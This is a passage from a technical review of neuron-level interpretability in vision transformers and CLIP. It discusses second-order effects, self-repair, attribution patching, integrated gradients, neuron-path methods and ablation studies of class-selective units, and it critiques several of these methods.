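### Late neurons with large effects on few images

Gandelsman and colleagues computed these effects for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. One layer at a time, they replaced the second-order effects of all the layer's neurons with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images and measured the accuracy. Accuracy fell most for the layers they number 8 to 10. They seem to count from 0, since they number the last attention layers 9 to 11, so layers 8 to 10 would be the 9th to 11th of the model's 12 blocks.

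Neurons in block 12 can't have a second-order effect, because no attention layer follows them. Early neurons have very little, even though the residual stream carries their output to the late attention layers too. They respond mostly to edges and textures, which probably become useful for classification only after other MLP layers have combined them. In the larger ViT-L/14, the drop was smaller and spread over more layers.

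The late peak is fairly close to what Vilas and colleagues found in supervised models, where MLP layers influenced a token's top class most around block 11. In both kinds of model, the neurons seem to add class information just before the final attention step collects it.

The researchers conclude that each neuron significantly affects less than 2% of images. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept each neuron's effect only on the images where it was largest and replaced it with its average on the rest. Accuracy dropped significantly when they replaced the effect only on the 100 images where it was largest.

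A neuron that has a large effect on only 2% of images is selective, but it isn't a class detector. Each ImageNet class accounts for about 0.1% of the images, so 2% is as many images as 20 classes contain. Each image also has many such neurons, about 61 on average if each of the 3,072 neurons in a layer has a large effect on 2% of images. In the paper's examples, the number is between 29 and 59.

### One direction per neuron

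The 24 fixed vectors of a neuron in block 10 could point in 24 different directions, and its effect could then point somewhere else on every image. Gandelsman and colleagues found that one direction per neuron is enough to preserve the model's accuracy. They took the images on which a neuron's effect was largest and computed the first principal component $r_i$ of these effects, which is the direction along which they vary most. They then replaced every effect with

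$$\phi_i(I) \approx x_i(I)\,r_i + b_i$$

where $x_i(I)$ is a number that depends on the image and $b_i$ is the neuron's average effect. Doing this for all neurons in a layer cost almost no accuracy.

In the layer the paper numbers 9, however, the first component explains only 48.2% of the variance, so the approximation is much better for predicting classes than for reproducing the effect itself. The remaining variance may not distinguish between classes, or it may average out when the effects of thousands of neurons add up.

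Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, found that one direction is not always enough to describe a neuron's effect. They studied a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, whose last layer uses attention to pool the image into one vector. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9% with one direction per neuron, and to 70.0% with four. It stayed at 70.7% when they split each neuron's effect by attention head and gave each neuron-head pair its own direction.

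The last result follows from the algebra. A pair's contribution is a number times one fixed vector, like each term in the formula for $\phi_i$, so one direction is enough to describe it. The loss for whole neurons, however, means that different heads turn the same neuron's output in usefully different directions. One neuron had its largest effects on images of butterflies, while its path through one head had its largest effects on clothing with butterflies on it. Some pairs appeared less polysemantic than whole neurons, but others still responded to unrelated things.

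### Self-repair

The second-order effect is only one part of a neuron's total influence, so one might expect that removing the total would do more damage. In the layer numbered 9, Gandelsman and colleagues found the opposite:

| What they replaced with its average | ImageNet accuracy | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.2% | – |
| Second-order effects | 29.6% | 48.2% |
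| Whole indirect effects | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Removing the second-order effects lowers accuracy by about 34 percentage points, compared with only about 11 when the neurons' influence is removed altogether. The accuracy of the unchanged model comes from the OpenCLIP documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, and the baseline in the experiment may differ a little.

Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of a network change their output when an earlier part is missing and so make up for some of the loss. Later layers can adjust in this way when the researchers replace activations, but not when they replace second-order effects, because that changes only the final sum after the model has finished its computation.

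Self-repair is different from redundancy. If neurons in another layer write the same concept, they reduce the effect of the ablation without changing what they do. But they reduce it equally in both experiments, so redundancy alone can't explain why the two results differ. Some component after the ablated layer must change its output in response to the ablation.

Researchers have observed such reactions more directly in language models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed single attention heads and measured how the direct effects of neurons in the last MLP layer changed. The change was negligible for roughly 60% of the neurons and varied in size for the rest. Part of the repair came from anti-erasure, in which neurons that normally cancel some of what the head writes cancel less once the head is gone.

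Anti-erasure also makes the 29.6% figure easy to misread. Suppose a neuron adds 1.0 to the score of the correct class through attention, and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 0.6. The neuron's net contribution is 0.4, so replacing the neuron lowers the score by 0.4. Removing only the second-order effect lowers the score by the full 1.0, because the later layer still subtracts 0.6 in response to a contribution that is no longer there. The second-order figure therefore measures how much class information the neurons send along one route, and 52.3% is a better measure of how much the prediction depends on them.

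The experiment also doesn't show which later parts of the model react. Later MLP neurons, changed attention weights and layer normalisation could all contribute. Self-repair in CLIP is still only inferred from the difference between two numbers.

The indirect effect's low share of explained variance probably has the same cause. The later layers respond differently to each image, so a neuron's total effect points in many directions and is difficult to describe in a few words.

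### Describing a neuron's effect in words

A neuron's direction $r_i$ lies in the space that CLIP uses for text, so it can be written as a weighted sum of text vectors:

$$r_i \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\, t_j$$

Only $m$ of the weights $\gamma_j$ may differ from zero. Gandelsman and colleagues chose the texts using orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm first picks the text that best matches the direction, then repeatedly picks the text that best matches the part of the direction still unexplained, until it has $m$ texts. It recalculates all the weights after each step.

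The candidates were either the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions. To get the descriptions, the researchers asked ChatGPT for characteristics that almost all images of an ImageNet class share, without naming the class. These are some of the texts with the largest positive weights:

| Neuron | Image descriptions | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | falling snowflakes, a person in extreme weather | snowy, frost, closings, advent |
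| 391 | a wooden sled, a wooden cutting board, beach accessories | woodworking, cedar, heirloom |
| 2137 | a lime garnish, candies in glass containers, a melting popsicle | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan |
| 2914 | a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a Bullmastiff's neck folds | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |

Neuron 4 looks like a winter neuron, since snow closes schools and Advent falls in December. Neuron 2137 could be about drinks and sweets. Neuron 2914 is the clearest case of several concepts in one neuron, and it has its largest effects on images of both cars and boats. The neck folds of a Bullmastiff don't fit with limousines, yachts and pinstriped suits, which arguably have luxury in common. The top 50 images for each of these neurons also show concepts that the first four texts don't mention.

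Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that neurons often correspond to several unrelated concepts. The images support this for the neurons shown, but they don't count how many neurons behave like neuron 2914 and how many like neuron 4. If the conclusion holds widely, calling a neuron a "yacht neuron" describes only part of what it does. The researchers also used the directions to outline objects in images and to create pictures that mislead CLIP.

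A few texts don't reproduce a neuron's direction very well. The researchers needed 128 texts per neuron to come close to the original accuracy, and the table shows only the first four. The model's output has 512 dimensions, and the best 128 of 30,000 vectors would probably approximate even an arbitrary direction fairly well. In their 2023 study of attention heads, Gandelsman and colleagues checked for this by replacing the text with random vectors, and found that text preserved more accuracy however many vectors they used. For neurons, they compared only different collections of text.

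The signs of the weights are also ambiguous. Neuron 974 has negative weights for "Photograph taken during a race" in one collection but positive weights for "runners" and "races" in the other, and sea animals have the opposite sign to races in both. This is probably because $r_i$ and $-r_i$ are equally valid as a principal component. Races and sea animals lie at opposite ends of this neuron's direction, but the weights alone aren't enough to determine which of them it promotes.

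Labels can also fail to describe what is obvious in the images. One neuron in Bu and Gandelsman's convolutional model has its largest effects on pictures of routers, yet the words with the largest weights include "kobe", "alfa" and "redmond". The label "routers" appears only for the neuron's path through one particular head. For the butterfly clothing, the labels included no text about clothing.

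### Routes that the formula leaves out

The second-order formula holds the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. But a neuron's output also enters the queries and keys of later attention layers, and can change which patches the class token attends to. The neurons that create high-norm tokens are an extreme case. Jiang and colleagues shifted the class token's attention to a different patch by moving the activity of about ten of these neurons, and the formula would not count any of that change as part of their effect.

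It also leaves out every route with more than one step. A neuron in block 10 is followed by the attention and MLP layers of blocks 11 and 12. Its output can pass through or bypass each of these four layers, which makes 16 routes. One is direct, and two go through a single attention layer. The other 13 go through at least one MLP layer or through both attention layers, and an early neuron has vastly more. The number of routes doesn't show how much each one contributes to the prediction, but self-repair suggests that some contribute a good deal.

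In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed routes through several MLP layers to study how CLIP recognises abstract concepts in icons. An icon for "angry", for example, might show a face and a fire. They replaced each MLP layer with a transcoder, which uses learned features that are rarely active, and traced positive contributions backwards from the concept's score, feature by feature. Features for colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects such as fire came between these and the abstract concept. A neuron that detects red could therefore support "angry" through object features such as fire, even if its own second-order effect had nothing to do with anger.

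Neurons also affect each other. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that a neuron that writes "dog" may not activate when another neuron writes "frog", so adding up effects measured separately can't predict what happens with an image that contains both animals.

### Models without a text encoder

DeiT, DINO and ordinary ViT classifiers have no text encoder, so there are no text embeddings to compare $r_i$ with. The derivation up to that point doesn't need text, however. For a supervised classifier, one can replace $P$ with the class head. Multiplying $v_iW^{m,h}$ by the class head then gives every neuron a fixed score for each class through each later attention head. This would correct class-head projection for the way attention transforms a neuron's output, but it can describe neurons only in terms of the model's own classes, which don't include concepts like "snowy".

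Balasubramanian and colleagues gave such models a wider vocabulary by translating their internal vectors into CLIP's space. They split the final representation $z$ of a model into the direct contributions $c_1, c_2, \dots$ of its attention heads and MLP layers, and trained a linear map $f_k$ for each, so that

$$\sum_k f_k(c_k) \approx z_{\text{CLIP}}$$

where $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's vector for the same image. The training also penalises maps that stretch some directions more than others, because a feature that dominates a component should still dominate it after translation.

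Balasubramanian and colleagues checked the result on DeiT, whose class head can describe each component directly in terms of ImageNet classes. On average, 18.5% of a component's top ten classes were the same before and after translation into CLIP's space, compared with 8% when all components shared a single map. Some of the other descriptions were close, but a translated label is much less reliable than one from the model's own head. The method also covers whole MLP layers, not single neurons, and only their direct contributions. They leave routes through later components to future work.

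Other approaches avoid the translation. Ding and colleagues also traced circuits in DINO, using a vector that represents the class in place of an encoded text. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) uses an image generator to turn the direct contributions of attention and MLP layers into pictures. For the two largest DINOv3 models, words written on pictures might take the place of a text encoder. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) found that writing "tiger" on a picture shifts the model's output in a direction that aligns with the direction for photographs of tigers. The smaller and older image-only models they tested showed little sign of organising written words by meaning, so this wouldn't work for most of the models in use.

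## Scoring neurons by their contribution to a class

The second-order effect follows a neuron's output along one kind of route. An attribution score estimates how much the neuron contributes to one class along all routes together. The exact contribution is the amount by which the logit of class $c$ falls when researchers replace the neuron's activation $a_i$ with a reference value $a_i^0$:

$$\Delta_i = z_c(a_i) - z_c(a_i^0)$$

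The reference value is usually zero or, in mean ablation, the neuron's average activation. Measuring $\Delta_i$ for each of ViT-B/16's 36,864 MLP neurons on 50 pictures of zebras takes about 1.8 million runs of the model. Attribution methods try to estimate $\Delta_i$ with far fewer runs.

### Activation size

The score that takes the least compute is the neuron's activation, $\mathrm{Attr}_i = a_i$. It doesn't depend on which class is being scored, so a neuron gets the same score for "zebra" as for "banana".

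Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tested this score in BERT, a language model with the same number of blocks and neurons as ViT-B/16. They had the model complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is" and looked for the "knowledge neurons" behind each answer. They selected neurons once by activation and once by integrated gradients, a method explained below:

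| | Selected by activation | Selected by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 3.96 | 4.13 |
| Neurons shared by facts of different kinds | 1.92 | 0.09 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability when zeroed | −1.47% | −29.03% |
| Change when doubled | −1.27% | +31.17% |

Almost half of the neurons selected by activation were the same for unrelated facts, and changing them hardly affected the answer. Image transformers have similar neurons. Yun and colleagues found two that were among the most active for most ImageNet classes.

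### Gradient times change

The gradient $\partial z_c/\partial a_i$ gives the change in the class logit per unit of activation, for very small changes. Attribution patching multiplies it by the actual difference from the reference value:

$$\hat\Delta_i = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_i}\,(a_i - \bar a_i)$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's average activation. If a neuron fires at 2.0, its average is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimate is 0.6. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients of all neurons, so the 50 zebra pictures need 50 forward and 50 backward passes. For a neuron's total over an image, one adds up the estimates for its 197 tokens.

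Nanda proposed the method for language models in *Attribution Patching*. In that setting, the reference value usually comes from a slightly altered version of the input text. The gradient runs back through all later layers, so unlike class-head projection, the method accounts for attention heads that rotate or reverse a neuron's output.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two situations in which gradient times change misses important components. The first is saturation, where the network's response is flat at the current activation but not at the reference value. If a model has two classes and a neuron raises the difference between their logits from 0 to 8, the favoured class has a probability of 0.9997. The probability curve is almost flat there, so the method predicts that removing the neuron would lower the probability by 0.003, but the real drop is 0.5. When applied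 to the logit difference, the method gives the correct answer of 8. *How to use and interpret activation patching* also recommends logit differences, because most effects add up in logits but not in probabilities.

Saturation can occur inside the network too, in attention weights or in a GELU. A neuron measured before its GELU may have a gradient near zero because its input is strongly negative. Measuring the activation after the GELU avoids this problem.

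The second situation is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises a class logit by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.10. If the linear estimate overstates the reduction by 10%, it gives −0.99 for that part and only 0.01 for the net effect. Kramár and colleagues reduce such errors by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Cancellation could well matter in image transformers, since the self-repair that Gandelsman and colleagues infer in CLIP also involves later layers counteracting a neuron's effect.

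Evidence on the size of the errors comes from language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and real effects for connections between components and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about twice as large as the real effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, developed a warning sign for unreliable estimates:

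$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^2 H|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the second derivative of the output score. The ratio compares the largest term the linear estimate leaves out with the estimate itself. In one model, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. The rule flagged 40% of all components, so roughly one in six estimates must have been off by more than half.

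Adding the missing term removed 56–67% of the error for neurons measured before the nonlinearity, but only 2–7% for neurons measured after it. Zhang and Wang say the second gain is small because the effect of those neurons is already nearly linear. That is plausible, but the gain would also be small if the remaining error were of a kind the term doesn't correct. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still lists the accuracy of attribution patching as an open problem, which its own tests only partly resolve.

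Nanda therefore uses the scores to choose which neurons to test with real interventions, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and so do Kramár and colleagues. Testing the top 100 neurons on an image takes 100 runs of the model, while testing every neuron would take 36,864.

Zhang used attribution patching to estimate which 50 neurons in the last block of DeiT-III matter most for each class. The estimate should be quite accurate there, because only the final normalisation and the class head come after these neurons. Zhang selected neurons by absolute attribution score, so they include neurons that suppress the class. On average, a selected neuron's activation separated images of the class from other images with a score of 0.853, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

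### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by adding up gradients along the way from the reference value to the actual activation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method for a network's inputs. Dai and colleagues applied it to neurons, starting from zero and using the probability $P$ of the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha a_i)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{a_i}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P\big(\tfrac{k}{20}a_i\big)}{\partial a_i}$$

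In the saturated two-class example, the 20-step sum gives about 0.45, close to the real drop of 0.5, while a single gradient gave 0.003. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested small networks whose inner workings the researchers had designed by hand, and also found integrated gradients much more resistant to saturation.

Dai and colleagues phrased each fact in several ways to filter out neurons that respond to a sentence's wording. They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum and recurred in most phrasings. They adjusted the cutoff until an average of two to five neurons remained.

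If the method varies only one neuron's activation, the exact integral equals $P(a_i) - P(0)$, the effect of setting the neuron to zero. Two runs of the model would measure that directly, so the method saves computation only when it varies many neurons together. Scoring BERT's 36,864 neurons separately, with 20 steps and nine phrasings, would take 6.6 million gradients per fact. Dai and colleagues needed only 13.3 seconds, so their implementation must have varied many neurons at once.

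In that case each score is a neuron's share of a joint effect. The shares add up to the whole, a property called completeness, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) writes out for inputs. For neurons that move together from zero it becomes

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Attr}_i = F(a_1, a_2, \dots) - F(0, 0, \dots)$$

where $F$ is the output of interest. Sharing helps when neurons are redundant. Suppose that two stripe detectors each fire at 1, and that the output is their sum but can't exceed 1. Zeroing either one changes nothing, because the other is enough. Joint integrated gradients give each of them 0.5.

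*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) defines a related score called conductance, which is computed by varying the network's input and measuring how the neurons' activations change in response. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that a neuron's total conductance equals its integrated gradient along the path the hidden layer takes as the input changes.

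The weakness of integrated gradients is that the scores depend on the starting value. A neuron that has an activation of 2 on every image and always adds 1 to the "zebra" logit gets a score of 1 if the path starts from zero, although it does nothing to distinguish zebras from other animals. If the path starts from the neuron's average activation, the score is 0.

Gradient scores can also count the same contribution twice across layers. If a neuron in block 5 triggers one in block 9, which then adds 1 to the "zebra" logit, each may get a score of 1, even though their combined effect is only 1. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by blocking gradients through later MLP layers, but this underrates neurons that act through those layers. The second-order effect underrates them too.

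More recent methods may replace integrated gradients. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with RelP, which treats attention weights and other nonlinear factors as constants when computing the gradient. RelP did better in almost all settings and needed one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce a language model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its scores by optimisation, but its only test on an image transformer scored the patches of a single picture, not neurons.

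### Knowledge neurons in image transformers

In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied Dai and colleagues' score to image models. They compared a supervised ViT-B/16 with MAE-B/16, which has almost the same design but was trained to fill in hidden patches before it was trained to classify. For each image, they computed integrated gradients for the probability of the correct class, using 20 steps from zero, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons. The distribution of these neurons across blocks was almost opposite in the two models, with blocks that held many in one model holding few in the other.

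The finding doesn't really support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that scoring neurons one by one misses how information passes through the network. They reason that every layer should contain at least one important neuron, but the two kinds of training may concentrate influential neurons at different depths. The zero starting value may also matter more in one model than in the other, if its neurons' activations are further from zero on average. Repeating the analysis with mean activations as the starting values would test this.

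### The neuron-path method

As an alternative, Wang and colleagues look for a neuron path, which consists of one MLP neuron from each block. They rate a set of neurons with activations $a_1, \dots, a_N$ by a joint attribution score:

$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha a_1, \dots, \alpha a_N)}{\partial a_l}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the probability of the image's true class. The activations of all neurons in the set increase together from zero to their actual values, and a sum over 20 steps approximates the integral. The formula uses a single activation per neuron for each image, although the model computes one for every token.

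ViT-B/16 has about $7 \times 10^{41}$ possible paths, so the search is greedy:

1. In block 1, compute the score of every neuron alone and keep the highest-scoring one.
2. In block 2, compute the joint score of every neuron together with the one already chosen, and again keep the best.
3. Continue in the same way to the last block, without revising earlier choices.

The search can miss a neuron that has little effect by itself but a large one in combination with a later neuron. Following the formula literally would also take a lot of computation, 737,280 gradient computations per image. Wang and colleagues report that an experiment on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took only 10 to 20 hours, so their code probably scores many candidates in one pass and approximates the formula.

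### What the joint score measures

The joint score isn't the path's real effect. Let $G_l$ be the average gradient for neuron $l$ as all the activations rise from zero. The formula then simplifies to

$$\mathrm{JAS} = \Big(\sum_n a_n\Big)\Big(\sum_l G_l\Big)$$

whereas completeness gives the real effect of the path as

$$F(a_1, \dots, a_N) - F(0, \dots, 0) = \sum_n a_n G_n$$

The correct sum multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's own gradient. The joint score also multiplies each activation by the gradients of the other neurons in the path. For a path of 12 neurons, this adds 132 unwanted products to the 12 correct ones.

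A small example, not taken from the paper, shows the difference. Let $F = w_1 - w_2$, with activations $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. The gradients are 1 and −1, so the joint score is $(2+1)(1-1) = 0$. But setting both neurons to zero lowers $F$ from 1 to 0, and multiplying each activation by its own gradient before summing gives the correct effect, $2 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 1$. The joint score can also be too high. For $F = w_1 + w_2$ with both activations at 1, it is 4, while the real effect is 2.

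The unwanted products can lead the search to the wrong neuron. Suppose that the path already contains a neuron with activation 2 and gradient 0.5, and that the next block offers two candidates:

| Candidate | Activation | Average gradient | What it really adds | Joint score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The search picks candidate A, which has no effect on the class but fires strongly.

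This problem appears in the published scores. Paths in ViT-L/32 have an average joint score of 1.0086, although no intervention can change a probability by more than 1. Paths in MAE-B/16 average only 0.0095, yet zeroing them does far more damage than in any other model tested. The score therefore can't be used to compare models. Within one model it may still work as a rough guide, and multiplying each activation by its own gradient would be an easy correction.

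### Zeroing and doubling the path

Wang and colleagues compared their paths with two baselines. The first takes the neuron with the highest activation in each block. The second, called Influence Pattern, raises the input image from zero and multiplies together how strongly each neuron on the path responds to the one before. For every image they found a path by each method, set its neurons to zero or doubled their activations, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points:

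| Intervention and method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/32 | MAE-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroed: highest activation | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |
| Zeroed: Influence Pattern | −0.50 | −1.24 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
| Zeroed: neuron path | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |
| Doubled: highest activation | −0.33 | −0.45 | −0.86 | −1.00 |
| Doubled: Influence Pattern | +0.46 | +0.83 | +1.12 | +4.15 |
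| Doubled: neuron path | +2.04 | +3.06 | +5.02 | +7.28 |

The paths contain neurons that affect the prediction. A path in a base-size model has only 12 of the model's 36,864 neurons, and zeroing the path had a larger effect than either baseline in all four models. As in BERT, the most active neurons mattered little in the three ViT models.

However, the comparison gives the neuron path an advantage, because only that method uses the true class. Activation size ignores the class, and the Influence Pattern formula in the paper's appendix stops at the last neuron on the path, so it has no term for the class score. A fairer baseline would pick the neuron in each block with the highest attribution-patching score for the true class. Without such a baseline, the results don't show that scoring neurons jointly works better than scoring them one at a time.

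Doubling also can't be used to improve a classifier in practice, because the search needs the correct label to find the neurons. If the search used the predicted class instead, doubling would mostly strengthen the model's existing prediction, whether right or wrong. The gain of 2.04 points in ViT-B/16 suggests that some misclassified images activate neurons that support the correct class, but too weakly for the model to predict it.

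The 26.50-point drop in MAE-B/16 may come partly from general damage, as when Jiang and colleagues switched off the neurons that create high-norm tokens. Zeroing a neuron can also push its activation far from its usual value. To find out whether the paths are specific to a class, Wang and colleagues could have replaced the activations with their averages, or ablated a path found for one class and measured the accuracy on others, but they did neither.

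### Paths within and between classes

The researchers then counted how often each neuron appeared in the paths of all 50 validation images in each class. In most blocks of ViT-B/16, a few neurons appeared much more often than the rest. They also put each class's counts into a table, with one row per block and one column per neuron, and compared classes by the cosine similarity of their tables. In the examples shown, the classes with the most similar paths tended to be related in meaning, and those with the least similar paths tended to be unrelated.

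The similarity between the paths of related classes fits the finding by Vilas and colleagues that single value vectors often favour several related classes. But the search method could produce part of this similarity. For each zebra picture, it looks for neurons that raise the probability of "zebra", so a neuron that writes the "zebra" direction is favoured whatever the picture shows. Related classes probably have similar class directions, which would make their paths similar. A useful control would be to search for "zebra" paths on pictures of other things. If the same neurons turned up, the paths would reflect the class head more than how the model recognises zebras.

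### The pruning test

In a last experiment, Wang and colleagues asked how few neurons a model needs. For each class they took 40 of the 50 images, found the highest-scoring neurons in every block, and kept those selected most often. They then tested the model on the other ten images with between 10% and 100% of the remaining neurons set to zero. With only five neurons per block left active, which would be 60 of the 36,864 in a base-size model, accuracy was 54.07%. They conclude that most neurons in image transformers are redundant.

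The appendix describes a problem with this test: the neurons kept are "tailored to each class". The model processes zebra pictures with only the zebra neurons switched on, and banana pictures with only the banana neurons, so the choice of neurons reveals part of the answer. A model that answered "zebra" whenever its zebra neurons were on, whatever the picture, would score 100% on zebra pictures without recognising anything.

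The neurons may work partly as a hint about the class, which could also explain why accuracy fell when more of them were kept. Those selected most often would probably give the strongest hint, and adding others could weaken it. If the test measured redundancy, keeping more of the original network should bring the model closer to its normal accuracy.

A simple baseline that kept the five most active neurons per block for each class had an accuracy of 53.20%, only 0.87 points below the neuron-path method. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each figure is about half a point. Yet zeroing the single most active neuron in each block had hardly changed the accuracy of the ViT models. Neurons chosen by activation can thus do well in the pruning test even if the model barely depends on them, so a good result there is weak evidence that the neuron-path method finds the important neurons.

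The comparison with ViT-Slim, an existing pruning method, has the same flaw. ViT-Slim reached 9.96% and the neuron-path method 67.7%, but ViT-Slim produces one smaller network for all classes and receives no information about the class of each test image. Wang and colleagues also point out that they trained ViT-Slim on little data. A fair test would keep one fixed set of neurons for all images, or also run each class's neurons on images of other classes, as Zhang does when extracting class circuits.

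## How many neurons a class decision depends on

Attribution scores rank neurons by their contribution to a class, but don't show how many of them the decision depends on. To test this, researchers can remove neurons and check whether the model still predicts the class, or keep only some neurons and find how few are enough to preserve the decision.

### Selective units and necessary units

Work on convolutional networks first raised the question of whether a unit that responds to one class is also one the network needs. A unit there is a feature map, the responses of one learned filter across the whole image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's selectivity as

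$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all other classes. The index runs from 0 to 1. A unit that fires at 1 for zebras and at 0.01 for each of 999 other classes scores 0.98, although its entropy is close to the maximum.

Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and compared how much this harmed the network's performance with how selective the unit was. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm than removing others. Almost all of that negative correlation came from early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. They warned that studying highly selective units might be a misleading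 way to understand a network.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides damage to single classes. They removed units from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which had been trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing another unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. A loss of 50 percentage points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

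Disabling a more selective unit tended to do more damage to the class it affected most, but the correlation was only about 0.22 in magnitude, according to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018). Some selective units were critical for a class, while many were unimportant.

Groups of units had much larger effects. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most for a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28%. Removing the top ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a similar contrast in work by Amjad and colleagues, who confirmed Morcos and colleagues' single-unit result but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed several units together.

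Ablation can only show what a trained network depends on. To find out whether networks need selective units at all, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, subtracted $\alpha$ times the average selectivity index from the training loss. A negative $\alpha$ discouraged selective units and a positive one encouraged them. In a network for CIFAR-10, they could cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. In another network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

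These results show that a network can learn to classify without class-selective units, but not that an ordinary network ignores the ones it has. The unit for beds is evidence that an ordinary network may use them.

### What replaces the neuron

The result of an ablation also depends on what the researchers put in the neuron's place. Consider a neuron that is silent on nine images out of ten and fires at 5 on the rest, so that its average activation is 0.5:

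| Replacement | Image where the neuron fires | Image where it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 becomes 0 | no change |
| Average over many images | 5 becomes 0.5 | 0 becomes 0.5 |
| Activation from a random other image | 5 usually becomes 0 | usually no change, but 0 becomes 5 one time in ten |

Zero is a natural replacement value for this neuron but a poor one for a neuron that fires at about 2 on every image. Later layers may depend on that constant contribution, so removing it can harm the model's performance even if the neuron carries no information about the class. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only the variation. The third method, resample ablation, uses only real activations but can introduce evidence for whatever the other image shows.

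Morcos and colleagues compared the first two methods in networks for CIFAR-10 and found mean ablation significantly more damaging. One possible reason, suggested by the table, is that if most units are silent most of the time, replacing hundreds of them with their averages makes them all slightly active on every image. With any of the three methods, self-repair in later layers can hide part of a neuron's effect.

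*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) removed the sets of nodes it had identified in transformer models, which lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points. Removing the same number of random nodes lowered it by 0.81 points, but random nodes are a weak control because many are barely active. The paper measured accuracy because layer normalisation can shrink differences in the logits even when the decision changes.

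Models also have a limited tolerance for losing random nodes. When Zhang applied mean ablation to a random 10% of all the nodes, DeiT-III kept 76% of its normal accuracy, while the older DeiT-B kept only 58%.

### A few critical neurons

In the single-neuron test from *ReMem*, the researchers zeroed one neuron $h$ at a time and recorded how much the final class token $F_i$ of image $i$ changed. The neuron's criticality is its largest relative effect on any image:

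$$\sigma(h) = \max_i \frac{\lVert F_i^{\,h \leftarrow 0} - F_i\rVert}{\lVert F_i\rVert}$$

They then created an optimised image for each of the ten most critical neurons in block 11. Each image showed complete objects and closely resembled the photograph that its neuron influenced most. The researchers conclude that one such neuron may be enough to recognise a class of similar images. In early blocks and in smaller models, they rarely found neurons whose images showed complete objects.

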